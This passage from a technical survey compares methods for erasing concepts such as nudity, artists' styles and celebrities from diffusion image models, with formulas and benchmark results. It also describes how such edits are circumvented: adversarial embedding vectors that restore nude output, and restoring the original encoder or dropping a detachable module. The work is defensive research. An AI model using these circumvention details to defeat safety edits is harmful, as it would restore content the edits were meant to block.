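| Prompts | Desired result | Before the edit | After TIME |
|---|---|---|---|
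| The edited prompt | new attribute | 10.5% | 88.1% |
| Related prompts | new attribute | 12.3% | 69.0% |
| Neighbouring prompts | no change | 90.1% | 68.3% |

About a fifth of the images for neighbouring prompts thus changed when they should not have. FID on ordinary captions improved slightly over the same edits, from 12.67 to 12.10, so this general quality measure did not reflect the damage. Raising $\lambda$ reduces unwanted changes to neighbouring prompts but weakens the edit. When Orgad and colleagues edited the model to place cows on a beach, low values of $\lambda$ also put goats there, while at high values the beach was missing from paintings of cows.

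### A list of concepts to preserve

TIME's penalty treats every direction in the space of text vectors alike. Unified Concept Editing (UCE), the method of Gandikota and colleagues, replaces it with a list of concepts whose outputs should stay the same. With $E$ as the set of concepts to erase and $P$ as the set to preserve, UCE minimises

$$\sum_{c_i\in E}\lVert W c_i - v_i^*\rVert_2^2 + \sum_{c_j\in P}\lVert W c_j - W_{\text{old}}\,c_j\rVert_2^2$$

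and the same derivation gives

$$W = \Big(\sum_{c_i\in E} v_i^* c_i^\top + \sum_{c_j\in P} W_{\text{old}}\,c_j c_j^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_{c_i\in E} c_i c_i^\top + \sum_{c_j\in P} c_j c_j^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

To erase an artist's style, the editor sets the destination to a general word such as "art". For nudity, the destination is the empty prompt. If a name has several tokens, UCE edits the vector of the last one. (Gandikota and colleagues also use the formula to change the mix of genders and races in images of occupations.)

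A small example shows the difference between the two penalties. Suppose text vectors have only two entries and $W_{\text{old}}$ is the identity matrix, so that every output equals its input. The target concept is $(1,0)$ and the destination is $(0,1)$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, TIME gives

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}0.1 & 0\\ 1 & 0.1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1.1 & 0\\ 0 & 0.1\end{pmatrix}^{-1} \approx \begin{pmatrix}0.09 & 0\\ 0.91 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

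UCE, with the neighbour $(0.6, 0.8)$ on its preserve list and no other penalty, gives

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0.75\\ 1 & 0.25\end{pmatrix}$$

The two matrices produce these outputs:

| Text vector | Role | After TIME | After UCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | target | (0.09, 0.91) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | neighbour on the preserve list | (0.05, 1.35) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (0.8, 0.6) | neighbour not on the list | (0.07, 1.33) | (0.45, 0.95) |
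| (0, 1) | destination | (0, 1) | (0.75, 0.25) |

TIME reduces the first entry of both neighbours almost to zero. Changing $\lambda$ doesn't solve the problem. At $\lambda = 1$ the first neighbour moves only to $(0.3, 1.1)$, but the target also moves only halfway, to $(0.5, 0.5)$.

UCE leaves the listed neighbour unchanged but still moves the unlisted one, by about half as much as TIME does. It also moves the destination. If the destination stood for "art", prompts for ordinary art would now produce different images. The editor could add $(0,1)$ to the preserve list, but no two-by-two matrix can satisfy all three conditions, so the formula would return a compromise.

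Real text vectors have room for more independent concepts, but their size also makes the inverse harder to obtain. The vectors in Stable Diffusion 1.4 have 768 entries, and each concept in $E$ or $P$ adds at most one independent direction to the matrix that the formula inverts, so the inverse doesn't exist with fewer than 768 independent concepts. Gandikota and colleagues solve this by also preserving the vectors along each coordinate axis. Together these add an identity matrix, which has the same effect as TIME's penalty. If no other concepts are preserved, UCE reduces to TIME.

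In practice, UCE uses both kinds of protection. With the general penalty, the preserved outputs are no longer exact. In the example, a penalty of 0.1 moves the listed neighbour's output from $(0.6, 0.8)$ to about $(0.53, 0.87)$.

### How many concepts UCE can erase

Gandikota and colleagues tested the limits of UCE on Stable Diffusion with a list of 1,000 artists, erasing some and preserving the rest. They then generated images from MS-COCO captions and used LPIPS to measure how much each image differed from the unedited model's image for the same prompt and seed.

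| Artists erased | CLIP score | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 31.32 | 14.49 | – |
| 1 | 31.35 | 14.37 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 31.48 | 15.56 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 31.22 | 15.10 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 30.08 | 15.09 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 21.06 | 72.40 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 16.79 | 85.48 | 0.47 |

With up to 100 artists erased, the images still match their captions and look about as realistic as before, although individual pictures change noticeably. With 500 erased, the model can no longer draw ordinary scenes properly. The table has no entries between 100 and 500, but sample images in styles on neither list began to deteriorate at about 300 erased artists.

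The formula suggests why this happens. Each erased artist adds a direction that must map to a general output such as "art", and removes a name from the preserve list. Once hundreds of directions map to nearly the same output, captions unrelated to painting are bound to overlap with some of those directions.

An editor who wants to remove even a few living artists has to assemble a long preserve list of other artists. When Gandikota and colleagues erased ten artists, they needed to preserve about 500 others before the edit had almost no effect on artists on neither list.

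Objects were easier to erase. Gandikota and colleagues removed ten object classes one at a time, including churches, golf balls and parachutes, without listing any concepts to preserve. On average, a classifier recognised the erased object in 2.6% of images, down from 78.2%, while recognition of the other nine classes rose slightly, from 78.2% to 79.8%. A church and a golf ball probably overlap much less than two painters' styles do, so the general penalty may have been enough. The result doesn't show that UCE can separate a target from a close neighbour without a list of concepts to preserve.

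### Repeating the edit

UCE changes the output for the vector that stands for "nudity", but another vector may still produce the old output. In the two-dimensional example, the edited matrix sends the vector $(-0.33, 1.33)$ to $(1, 0)$, the original output for the target.

Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, use such vectors to strengthen the edit. Their method, RECE, starts from a version of UCE with a separate weight for each kind of protection:

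$$\min_W \sum_{c_i\in E}\lVert W c_i - W_{\text{old}}\,c_i^*\rVert_2^2 + \lambda_1\sum_{c_j\in P}\lVert W c_j - W_{\text{old}}\,c_j\rVert_2^2 + \lambda_2\lVert W - W_{\text{old}}\rVert_F^2$$

After this first edit, RECE looks for the vector $c'$ that comes closest to recovering the target. A single vector has to work for all the edited key and value matrices together, so the search is another least-squares problem, and it too has a closed-form solution:

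$$c' = \Big(\lambda I + \sum_l W_{\text{new},l}^\top W_{\text{new},l}\Big)^{-1}\Big(\sum_l W_{\text{new},l}^\top W_{\text{old},l}\Big)\,c$$

Here $c$ is the original vector for the target, and $l$ indexes the edited matrices. When Gong and colleagues supplied $c'$ to a UCE-edited Stable Diffusion 1.4 in place of a prompt, the model generated nude images again. RECE then applies the closed-form edit to $c'$ as well, looks for the next such vector, and repeats.

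The term $\lambda I$ keeps $c'$ short. Erasing a shorter $c'$ disturbs other concepts less, and erasing a vector of zeros would leave the matrix unchanged. Without $\lambda I$, the edited model could no longer generate unrelated subjects well. Gong and colleagues used three rounds for nudity and one for artistic styles, and the whole procedure took about three seconds.

To measure the effect, they generated one image for each of the 4,703 I2P prompts and counted body parts with NudeNet at a threshold of 0.6. The count was 646 for the original model, 186 after UCE and 66 after RECE. These totals include feet, bellies and armpits. Counting only breasts (of women and men), genitals and buttocks, the figures are 304, 75 and 18, so the improvement is proportionally larger for the parts that matter most. General quality fell slightly, with a CLIP score of 31.26 after UCE and 30.95 after RECE.

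The vector $c'$ may not correspond to any sequence of words, so someone who can only type prompts might never reach it, but anyone who has downloaded the model can supply it directly. Erasing $c'$ may also leave other vectors with a similar effect, and each further round of erasure changes the matrices again.

### Editing fewer layers

TIME, UCE and RECE all change every cross-attention layer in the U-Net. Two methods use the localization results to edit less of the model.

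Diff-QuickFix, which Basu and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't touch the U-Net at all. It edits one matrix in the text encoder's first self-attention layer, the layer that causal tracing had identified in Stable Diffusion 1.4. This matrix, $W_{\text{out}}$, converts the result of the attention operation into the layer's output. The editor supplies pairs of captions, such as one that names the Eiffel Tower and one that names the Taj Mahal. Let $k_i$ be the vector that reaches $W_{\text{out}}$ for the last token of the subject in the first caption, and $v_i$ the output that the original matrix gives for the second. The new matrix is

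$$W_{\text{out}} = \Big(\lambda W_{\text{out}}^{\text{old}} + \sum_i v_i k_i^\top\Big)\Big(\lambda I + \sum_i k_i k_i^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

This is TIME's formula applied at a different place in the model. The edit takes less than a second, and its CLIP scores for removal were similar to those of two fine-tuning methods that took about a thousand times as long. Editing any of the 11 later self-attention layers in the encoder had no useful effect, which supports the tracing result. Basu and colleagues also removed the styles of 50 artists at once, which lowered the similarity between the images and the artists' names from 0.29 to 0.21. Changing the model's US president from Donald Trump to Joe Biden, who was president at the time, raised the score for Biden from 0.22 to 0.29 and lowered the score for Trump from 0.28 to 0.23.

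Because the edit acts on words, it can fail when a prompt evokes the concept indirectly. An edit that removed "Van Gogh" also suppressed the style for the misspelling "van gog" and the description "Dutch artist with one ear", but "Starry Night painting" still brought it back. Replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Taj Mahal did not remove the tower from views of Paris. The U-Net can still draw everything it could before, so a user can undo the edit completely by restoring the original text encoder. This is a serious weakness for open-weight models, since the original encoder is public.

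LocoEdit, which Basu and colleagues published in 2024, again edits the key and value matrices, but only in the layers that LocoGen has found, which are two of the 16 cross-attention layers in Stable Diffusion 1.5. It uses TIME's objective with a separate penalty for each type of matrix, and maps only the last token of the subject, such as "Gogh", to the matching token in a prompt without the attribute.

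LocoEdit removed styles and objects and updated facts in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, OpenJourney and Stable Diffusion XL. It updated facts about equally well in all four models. Removing styles lowered the CLIP score more in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and OpenJourney than in the other two.

LocoEdit failed on DeepFloyd, probably because of the choice of token. In a CLIP text encoder, the vector for "Gogh" can contain the whole name. In DeepFloyd's T5 encoder, the tokens after "Gogh" also carry information about the artist, and LocoEdit does not change their outputs. An edit to the right layers can therefore fail if it covers only some of the vectors that carry the concept into them.

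### Sparse edits for larger models

Stable Diffusion XL has about 340 million key and value parameters in its cross-attention layers, compared with 19 million in Stable Diffusion 1.5. In *Empty Space*, Novello and Tonello (2026) found that closed-form edits often stop working at this size. When they used UCE to erase Van Gogh from Stable Diffusion XL, the CLIP score for his style fell only from 33.81 to 33.56.

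They attribute this to the much larger number of parameters, because the model may spread its information about a concept across large, partly redundant matrices. They also note that UCE's squared penalty tends to produce tiny changes throughout a matrix. Their method, SPACE, keeps UCE's full objective $\mathcal{L}(W)$, with both kinds of protection, and adds the absolute size of every entry:

$$\min_W \mathcal{L}(W) + \lambda\sum_{i,j}|w_{ij}|$$

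This extra term pushes small entries to zero. It also has a sharp corner at zero, so a single formula no longer gives the answer. SPACE instead alternates between a small step that reduces $\mathcal{L}$ and a shrinking step that moves each entry towards zero by a fixed amount, setting it to zero if it would cross over. Novello and Tonello normally run 1,000 of these updates. Each update uses only the matrices and text vectors, without generating an image or running the U-Net.

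SPACE lowered the score for Van Gogh on Stable Diffusion XL to 30.00. It also left 80–90% of the entries in the edited matrices at zero, which reduced their storage from 630 to 188 megabytes. This could save a lot of space for someone who needs many edited versions of one model.

The erasure itself is less convincing. CLIP accuracy, an automatic check of whether the images still match the artist, fell from 100% to only 72% for Van Gogh. It fell to 58% for Picasso, whom the edit was supposed to leave alone, so the edit harmed a retained concept more than the target. The penalty may explain part of this, because it applies to the entries of $W$ and not to the difference between $W$ and $W_{\text{old}}$. It makes the finished matrix sparse by removing most of the original weights, so the edit changes most of the matrix.

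### Rotating the outputs

All the weight edits described so far amount to adding something to the old matrix. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, multiply it instead:

$$W = P\,W_{\text{old}}, \qquad P^\top P = I$$

The condition on $P$ lets it rotate or reflect the layer's outputs but not stretch them or change the angles between them. Sun and colleagues chose this condition after a small experiment with the word "cat". Halving all the key and value weights hardly changed the cat. Rotating all the columns of each matrix together changed what the model generated, and rotating each column separately ruined the image. They concluded that direction carries most of a concept's meaning and that the angles between columns matter for general quality. A test on one word is weak evidence for such a general claim, so the case for the method depends mainly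 on its results.

In its simplest form, Orthogonal Concept Erasure (OCE) has the same aims as UCE. It sends each target to its destination and keeps the retained concepts in place, but it allows only orthogonal matrices. The solution starts from

$$M = W_{\text{old}}\Big(\sum_{c_i\in E} c_i^* c_i^\top + \sum_{c_j\in P} c_j c_j^\top\Big)W_{\text{old}}^\top$$

The sums in brackets are the ones in UCE's formula. OCE replaces UCE's multiplication by an inverse with a singular value decomposition, $M = U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal and $\Sigma$ is diagonal. The best choice is then $P = UV^\top$. For retained concepts, Sun and colleagues use a few neighbours of the target and a summary of all the tokens in 30,000 MS-COCO captions, which they compute once and reuse.

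In the two-dimensional example, this version sends the target $(1,0)$ to about $(-0.14, 0.99)$, the listed neighbour $(0.6, 0.8)$ to $(0.71, 0.71)$ and the unlisted one $(0.8, 0.6)$ to $(0.48, 0.88)$. All keep a length of 1, whereas TIME stretched the unlisted neighbour to 1.33. But this version no longer preserves the listed neighbour exactly. An orthogonal matrix also can't map two different outputs to the same value, so it can't move "Van Gogh" onto "art" while leaving "art" where it was.

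Matching many targets to their destinations one by one creates conflicts, so the full method treats them as a group. It finds the subspace (the set of directions) that the targets' outputs span and the subspace that the destinations' outputs span, then turns the targets' subspace away from directions outside the destinations' subspace. It still constrains each retained concept individually.

Sun and colleagues compared the methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 by erasing 100 celebrities and preserving 100 others, using a celebrity detector to evaluate the results. SPEED, one of the methods tested, is another closed-form edit that restricts its changes to directions the retained concepts don't use, while MACE relies on training. FID here compares the edited model's images of ordinary scenes with the unedited model's.

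| Method | Erased celebrities still recognised | Other celebrities still recognised | FID | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 99.2% | 97.5% | – | – |
| UCE | 58.7% | 76.8% | 28.1 | 2.1 |
| RECE | 0.0% | 21.8% | 140.1 | 25.0 |
| MACE | 8.0% | 91.6% | 20.9 | 1,800 |
| SPEED | 5.2% | 92.7% | 18.4 | 5.0 |
| OCE | 3.4% | 94.4% | 18.3 | 4.3 |

RECE removed every target but also destroyed most of the other faces, which suggests that its repeated rounds don't suit long lists. OCE did much better than UCE and slightly better than SPEED, but its advantage doesn't come from the rotation alone. With individual targets instead of subspaces, OCE left 7.6% of the erased celebrities recognisable and preserved 91.4% of the others, a little worse than SPEED on both counts. The 4.3 seconds exclude the one-off caption summary, which takes about three seconds.

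The gain is smaller for single artistic styles. For Van Gogh, the CLIP score was 21.08 after OCE and 21.22 after UCE, but OCE changed ordinary scenes much less, with an FID of 7.15 compared with 14.53. Combining OCE with RECE's repeated rounds lowered the rate at which NudeNet found sexual content in images generated from I2P prompts from 0.11 to 0.05.

FLUX.1 has no separate cross-attention layers, so Sun and colleagues edited layers that process the prompt's embeddings instead. Their sample images show Mickey Mouse, Van Gogh's style and Elon Musk removed, while Pikachu, Snoopy and Monet's style remain. They warn that the decomposition requires more computation in larger models and that erasing a concept may produce something between that concept and its intended replacement.

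### Removing only what the target does not share

The last variation changes value vectors while the model runs, without changing the weights. It builds on AdaVD, a 2025 method that records the value vector $t$ of the target concept and subtracts that direction from the value vectors of each new prompt. But the vector for Snoopy also contains features shared by many cartoon characters, so erasing Snoopy with AdaVD can also damage images of Mickey Mouse.

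Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, correct the direction before subtracting it. Their method, CARE, records the value vectors of a few retained concepts, usually six, as the rows of a matrix $B$. With $M$ retained concepts, the new direction is

$$d = \Big(\tfrac{1}{M}B^\top B + \gamma I\Big)^{-1} t$$

The inverse shrinks the parts of $t$ that the retained concepts share and leaves the rest relatively strong. CARE then changes each value vector $v$ to

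$$v' = v - \delta\,\frac{d\cdot v}{d\cdot d}\,d$$

where $\delta$ is a gate that stays close to zero unless $v$ resembles the target. A very large $\gamma$ makes $d$ point the same way as $t$, which gives AdaVD again.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose the target is $(1,0)$, the only retained concept is $(0.6, 0.8)$, $\gamma$ is 0.2 and the gate is 1. AdaVD would move the retained concept to $(0, 0.8)$, while CARE moves it only to about $(0.49, 0.86)$. However, CARE also leaves the target with about half its length, at $(0.25, 0.43)$, whereas AdaVD would remove it entirely.

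On Stable Diffusion 1.4, Upman and colleagues often improved both removal and preservation. When they erased Snoopy, the CLIP score for Snoopy was 19.42, compared with 20.28 for AdaVD, and the FID for Mickey Mouse was 4.43, compared with 5.72. But similar targets are harder to remove together. When they erased both characters, Mickey's CLIP score was 22.55, compared with 19.93 for AdaVD and 26.57 for the unedited model.

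The result depends on both $\gamma$ and the retained concepts in $B$. For Bruce Lee, $\gamma$ values of 0.05 and 0.1 left the CLIP score near 30, almost the same as in the unedited model, while 0.2 lowered it to 17.19. With closely related people in $B$, the score was 22.88, because CARE then protected much of what made the target recognisable. UCE's preserve list works best when it includes the concepts at risk, but CARE does better with examples that show what faces have in common without closely resembling the target.

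CARE takes 1.2 seconds to prepare and adds 0.7% to AdaVD's time per image. If CARE had no gate and used one direction for all token positions, an editor could multiply the subtraction into the value matrix and store the result as an ordinary weight edit. The published version must run as separate code alongside the model, so anyone who downloads the model can leave CARE out.

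## Retraining selected parameters to suppress a concept

Fine-tuning runs the denoising network, whereas closed-form edits compute new weights from text vectors alone. At each of several hundred steps, the program compares the network's prediction with a target and slightly adjusts the chosen weights to bring the two closer. This usually takes minutes or hours instead of seconds, but it can change any layer, including those that never receive the prompt.

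### Erased Stable Diffusion

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which many later papers use as a starting point or a baseline. It needs only the concept's name, with no example images. The aim is to make an image $x$ less likely the more strongly the original model associates it with the concept $c$:

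$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

Here $\theta^*$ stands for the original weights, which stay frozen, $\theta$ for the edited weights, and $\eta$ for the strength of the erasure. By Bayes' rule, $P(c\mid x)$ is proportional to $P(x\mid c)/P(x)$. Taking logarithms and then gradients with respect to the image turns the right-hand side into

$$\nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x) - \eta\,\big[\nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x\mid c) - \nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x)\big]$$

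A diffusion model's noise predictions estimate these gradients, up to a factor that depends only on the time step. Replacing each gradient with the matching prediction gives the target and the loss:

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,\varnothing) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big]$$

$$L_{\text{ESD}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_{\text{target}}\rVert_2^2\right]$$

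The target is the formula for classifier-free guidance with a guidance scale of $-\eta$. Each training step works as follows:

1. The edited model partly denoises a random latent, using a prompt that names the concept.
2. The frozen model predicts the noise in that latent twice, once with the prompt and once without.
3. The program combines the two predictions into the target and adjusts the chosen weights so that the edited model's prediction moves towards it.

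Suppose one entry of the frozen model's prediction is 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 for "Van Gogh". With $\eta = 1$, the target is $-0.1$, as far below 0.2 as the original prediction was above it. Ordinary guidance then enlarges this difference. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the original model's guided prediction for this entry would be 2.45, while a perfectly trained edited model's would be $-2.05$, provided its prediction for the empty prompt had not changed.

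Gandikota and colleagues ran 1,000 such steps on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and compared two choices of weights. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, while ESD-u trains the rest of the U-Net. When they generated two similar cars from different prompts, cross-attention contributed to the car only if the prompt contained the word "car", but self-attention contributed either way. ESD-x is therefore suited to removing the style of an artist named in the prompt. It removed Van Gogh's style from prompts with his name and barely affected other painters' styles, whereas ESD-u also removed features of his style from their pictures. Nudity often appears without any mention in the prompt, so they used ESD-u to remove it.

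On the I2P prompts, ESD-u lowered the number of images with exposed body parts from 796 to 134. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which its developers trained on filtered images for 150,000 GPU-hours, still produced 417. In a test of artistic imitation, 13 people compared single images with five real works by an artist and rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the same artist had made them. Stable Diffusion's imitations averaged 3.21, slightly above real works by a similar artist (3.16). After ESD-x, the average was 1.12.

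ESD handled objects less well. Recognition of the erased class fell from 78.2% to 12.6%, but recognition of the other nine classes also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%. UCE's closed-form edit did better on both counts in the same kind of test. Churches remained recognisable in 54.2% of images because training had removed details such as crosses but left the buildings. A stronger push helps only a little and costs a lot:

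| Erasure strength $\eta$ | Nudity removed | Loss of accuracy on ordinary objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

### Training towards a substitute

ESD specifies what the model should move away from but not what it should draw instead. Concept ablation, which Kumari (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text to Image Diffusion Models*, introduced, supplies a substitute $\hat{c}$, usually a broader category. To erase "Grumpy Cat", a cat famous on the internet, the editor trains the model to respond to that name as the original model responds to "cat":

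$$L_{\text{CA}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,\hat{c})\rVert_2^2\right]$$

The two methods also train on different noisy latents, which are partly denoised images of the target in ESD and of the substitute in concept ablation.

A target concept may have several reasonable substitutes. Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* that "Barack Obama" could become "person" or "U.S. president". If the model represents the substitute very differently from the target, training has to change the weights a lot to map the target to the substitute, which can make the model worse at generating similar concepts such as "Will Smith".

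Their own method trains the key and value matrices of cross-attention but doesn't force the target all the way to the substitute. With $c$ and $\hat{c}$ now standing for the text vectors of the target and the substitute, and $\cos$ for the cosine of the angle between two vectors, its two main losses are

$$L_{\text{push}} = \max\!\big(0,\ \cos(Wc,\,W_{\text{old}}c) - m_{\text{push}}\big)$$

$$L_{\text{pull}} = \max\!\left(0,\ m_{\text{pull}} - \frac{\cos(Wc,\,W_{\text{old}}\hat{c})}{\cos(W_{\text{old}}c,\,W_{\text{old}}\hat{c})}\right)$$

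The first loss stops acting once the target's output has turned far enough from its original direction. The second acts only if the output loses too much of its original similarity to the substitute. Chatthee and colleagues set $m_{\text{pull}}$, the fraction of that similarity to be kept, to 0.4. The second loss therefore acts on a target that starts with a similarity of 0.9 if it falls below 0.36, and on one that starts at 0.4 if it falls below 0.16. Other terms keep the substitute's own output and the model's prediction for an empty prompt from changing.

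On Stable Diffusion 1.4, this approach balanced removal and preservation better than ESD, concept ablation, MACE or UCE for celebrities, artistic styles, and commercial characters and products. No method had access to the retained concepts during training, which makes the comparison a fair test of unforeseen damage but puts UCE at a disadvantage, because UCE relies on a list of concepts to preserve.

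### Choosing smaller sets of weights

Three methods from 2023 and 2024 train far fewer parameters than ESD-u, and each selects them differently.

SalUn selects which weights to retrain based on the target concept. It computes the gradient of an erasure loss for every weight, which shows how strongly a small change in that weight would affect the loss. It then trains only the weights with the largest gradients. These can lie anywhere in the network, so SalUn edits scattered weights instead of whole layers.

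MACE and SPM leave the original matrix $W$ alone and train a small addition to it. The usual form is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds the product of two narrow matrices:

$$W' = W + UD$$

$D$ reduces the layer's input to a few numbers, and $U$ expands them to the size of the output. In the deepest cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4, a key matrix has 1,280 × 768 entries, or about 983,000. If $D$ reduces the input to five numbers, $U$ and $D$ together have 10,240 entries, about 1% as many.

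SPM uses the smallest possible adapter, which reduces its input to a single number. It also has a loss that protects concepts unrelated to the target. Adapters are easy to store and share, but one that comes separately from the model is also easy to leave out, so Chatthee and colleagues excluded detachable modules from their comparison.

MACE, which its developers designed to erase many concepts at once, combines LoRA with closed-form edits. A text encoder mixes the meaning of a name into the other words of a prompt, so MACE first uses a closed-form edit to remove those traces. It then trains one LoRA for each target. A segmentation program outlines the target in sample images, and training reduces the attention that the target's tokens receive inside the outline:

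$$L_{\text{attn}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert A \odot M\rVert_F^2\right]$$

Here $A$ is the attention map for those tokens, $M$ is 1 inside the outline and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies the two entry by entry. Finally, another least-squares fit merges all the LoRAs into one set of weights.

### Erasing related concepts as a group

Training a separate LoRA for every concept becomes wasteful as the number of concepts grows, and it can damage what the targets have in common. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that erasing more and more celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 eventually spoiled its images of "person".

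Tu and colleagues' method, SuPLoRA, first uses a language model to group targets that share a parent concept. Jays, macaws and bald eagles, for example, go under "bird". They then train one LoRA per group with MACE's attention loss plus the ordinary denoising loss on the parts of the image outside the target.

To protect the parent, they choose $D$ before training and then keep it fixed. They collect text vectors from descriptions of the parent, find the main directions these vectors span, and build $D$ from directions at right angles to them. For any text vector $h$ in the parent's span, $Dh = 0$, so

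$$W'h = Wh + UDh = Wh$$

whatever values training gives to $U$. In two dimensions, let "bird" be $(0,1)$, "macaw" $(0.8,0.6)$ and $D = (1\;\;0)$. "Bird" produces 0 and keeps its old output, while "macaw" produces 0.8, which $U$ can use to change the output. The protection becomes approximate when a later step merges the groups' LoRAs into one matrix.

Tu and colleagues tested the methods by erasing 30 celebrities, 30 kinds of object and four pornographic concepts. They also measured how well each edited model still drew 100 other celebrities and 100 other objects:

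| Method | Erased celebrities recognised | Erased objects recognised | Other celebrities recognised | Other objects recognised | Nudity detections on I2P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 1.7% | 15.4% | 3.4% | 52.5% | 399 |
| ESD-u | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 7.6% | 59 |
| UCE | 9.9% | 7.8% | 73.6% | 47.9% | 163 |
| SPM | 10.0% | 65.0% | 78.5% | 63.5% | 639 |
| MACE | 6.3% | 9.2% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 158 |
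| SuPLoRA | 7.5% | 4.2% | 83.4% | 65.0% | 121 |

ESD, designed to erase single concepts, also erased nearly all the other celebrities. SPM preserved objects well partly because it failed to remove most of the ones it should have. MACE removed far more of them but also lost many objects it should have kept. SuPLoRA has the best overall balance between removal and preservation, although another table in the paper gives 61.5% for the other objects instead of 65.0%, which would put it slightly behind SPM on that measure.

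Most of the protection for parent concepts came from training only $U$, rather than from the careful choice of $D$. The CLIP score for these concepts was 25.19 with an ordinary LoRA, 26.08 with $D$ fixed at random values, and 26.21 with the chosen $D$. Grouping mainly saved space, cutting the LoRA parameters from 28.5 to 7.1 megabytes, while removal and preservation hardly changed. The approach also needs targets that share a parent, so it is less useful for unrelated concepts.

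### Changing the objective for rectified flow

ESD's loss is easy to rewrite for FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3. These models predict a velocity instead of noise, so the target becomes

$$v_{\text{target}} = v_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,\varnothing) - \eta\,\big[v_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,c) - v_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big]$$

Deciding which weights to train is harder with joint attention, because it lacks the boundary between cross-attention and the rest of the network that ESD-x and ESD-u depend on. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) also points to FLUX's rotary position embedding, which marks each token's position by rotating its query and key vectors.

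EraseAnything (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) was the first erasure method designed for these models. It trains LoRAs on two levels. According to *FlowErase-OPD* (2026), the lower level combines the velocity version of ESD's loss with a penalty on attention to the target's tokens. The upper level protects unrelated concepts with a contrastive loss that penalises the model for confusing them with the target.

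The two aims often conflict, because a weight change that removes nudity may also damage ordinary portraits. In the 2026 successor, EraseAnything++, Fan and colleagues limit how much damage each training step may do. Let $g_e$ be the gradient of the erasure loss, $g_p$ the gradient of the preservation loss, and $\varepsilon$ the harm allowed per unit of step size. The program subtracts a small multiple of the direction $d$ from the weights, where

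$$d = g_e + \lambda g_p, \qquad \lambda = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{-g_p\cdot g_e - \varepsilon}{\lVert g_p\rVert^2}\right)$$

If the two gradients agree, $\lambda$ is zero and the update follows $g_e$. If $g_e = (1,0)$ and $g_p = (-1,1)$, following $g_e$ would increase the preservation loss. With $\varepsilon = 0$, the formula changes the direction to $(0.5,0.5)$, which to a first approximation leaves that loss unchanged. Setting $\varepsilon$ to 0.5 gives $(0.75,0.25)$, which erases the concept faster but increases the preservation loss somewhat. Computing both gradients doubles the computation per step, so Fan and colleagues use an approximation that needs only one pass.

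*GEM* starts instead from EraseFlow, an earlier method that trains on the whole path from noise to image. EraseFlow records the path the original model takes for a safe prompt $\hat{c}$, then raises the probability that the edited model follows the same path for the unsafe prompt $c$. If each step has a little Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma_t^2$ and length $\Delta_t$, the log-probability of one step is

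$$\log p_\theta(z_{t-1}\mid z_t,c) = -\frac{\Delta_t^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\,\lVert v_\theta(z_t,t,c) - v_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,\hat{c})\rVert_2^2 + \text{constant}$$

Making the safe path more likely therefore means matching the safe velocity at every step, which amounts to applying concept ablation's loss along the whole path. The GEM team tested this simplification on FLUX.1 [dev] with the nudity prompts from I2P. With EraseFlow's original loss, 9.8% of images were unsafe, compared with 8.5% with the simplified loss.

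GEM then adds a push away from the unsafe velocity:

$$d_{\text{pos}} = \lVert v_\theta(z_t,t,c) - v_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,\hat{c})\rVert_2, \qquad d_{\text{neg}} = \lVert v_\theta(z_t,t,c) - v_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,c)\rVert_2$$

$$L_{\text{GEM}} = \max(0,\ d_{\text{pos}} - \eta\, d_{\text{neg}})$$

With $\eta = 1$, the setting for nudity, the loss reaches zero once the edited model's velocity is at least as close to the safe prediction as to the unsafe one, so the model need not match the safe prediction exactly. GEM trains only on the first ten denoising steps and takes all ten from a single path, whereas ESD must run the sampler again for every training example. For nudity, GEM trains LoRAs on the query and key matrices of the FLUX blocks that keep text and image separate.

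The GEM paper also tested older methods on FLUX.1 [dev]. The table shows how often NudeNet found nudity in images generated from four sets of prompts: I2P's nudity prompts, T2I-RiskyPrompts' pornography prompts, adversarial prompts from Ring-A-Bell, and simple requests such as "a photo of a naked person". FID compares images of ordinary scenes before and after the edit.

| Method | I2P | T2I-RiskyPrompts | Ring-A-Bell | Simple requests | FID | Minutes |
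|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 20.2% | 51.6% | 63.9% | 77% | 0 | – |
| ESD | 17.6% | 46.9% | 62.1% | 56% | 4.1 | 32.4 |
| UCE | 18.7% | 49.3% | 55.4% | 73% | 2.5 | 0.2 |
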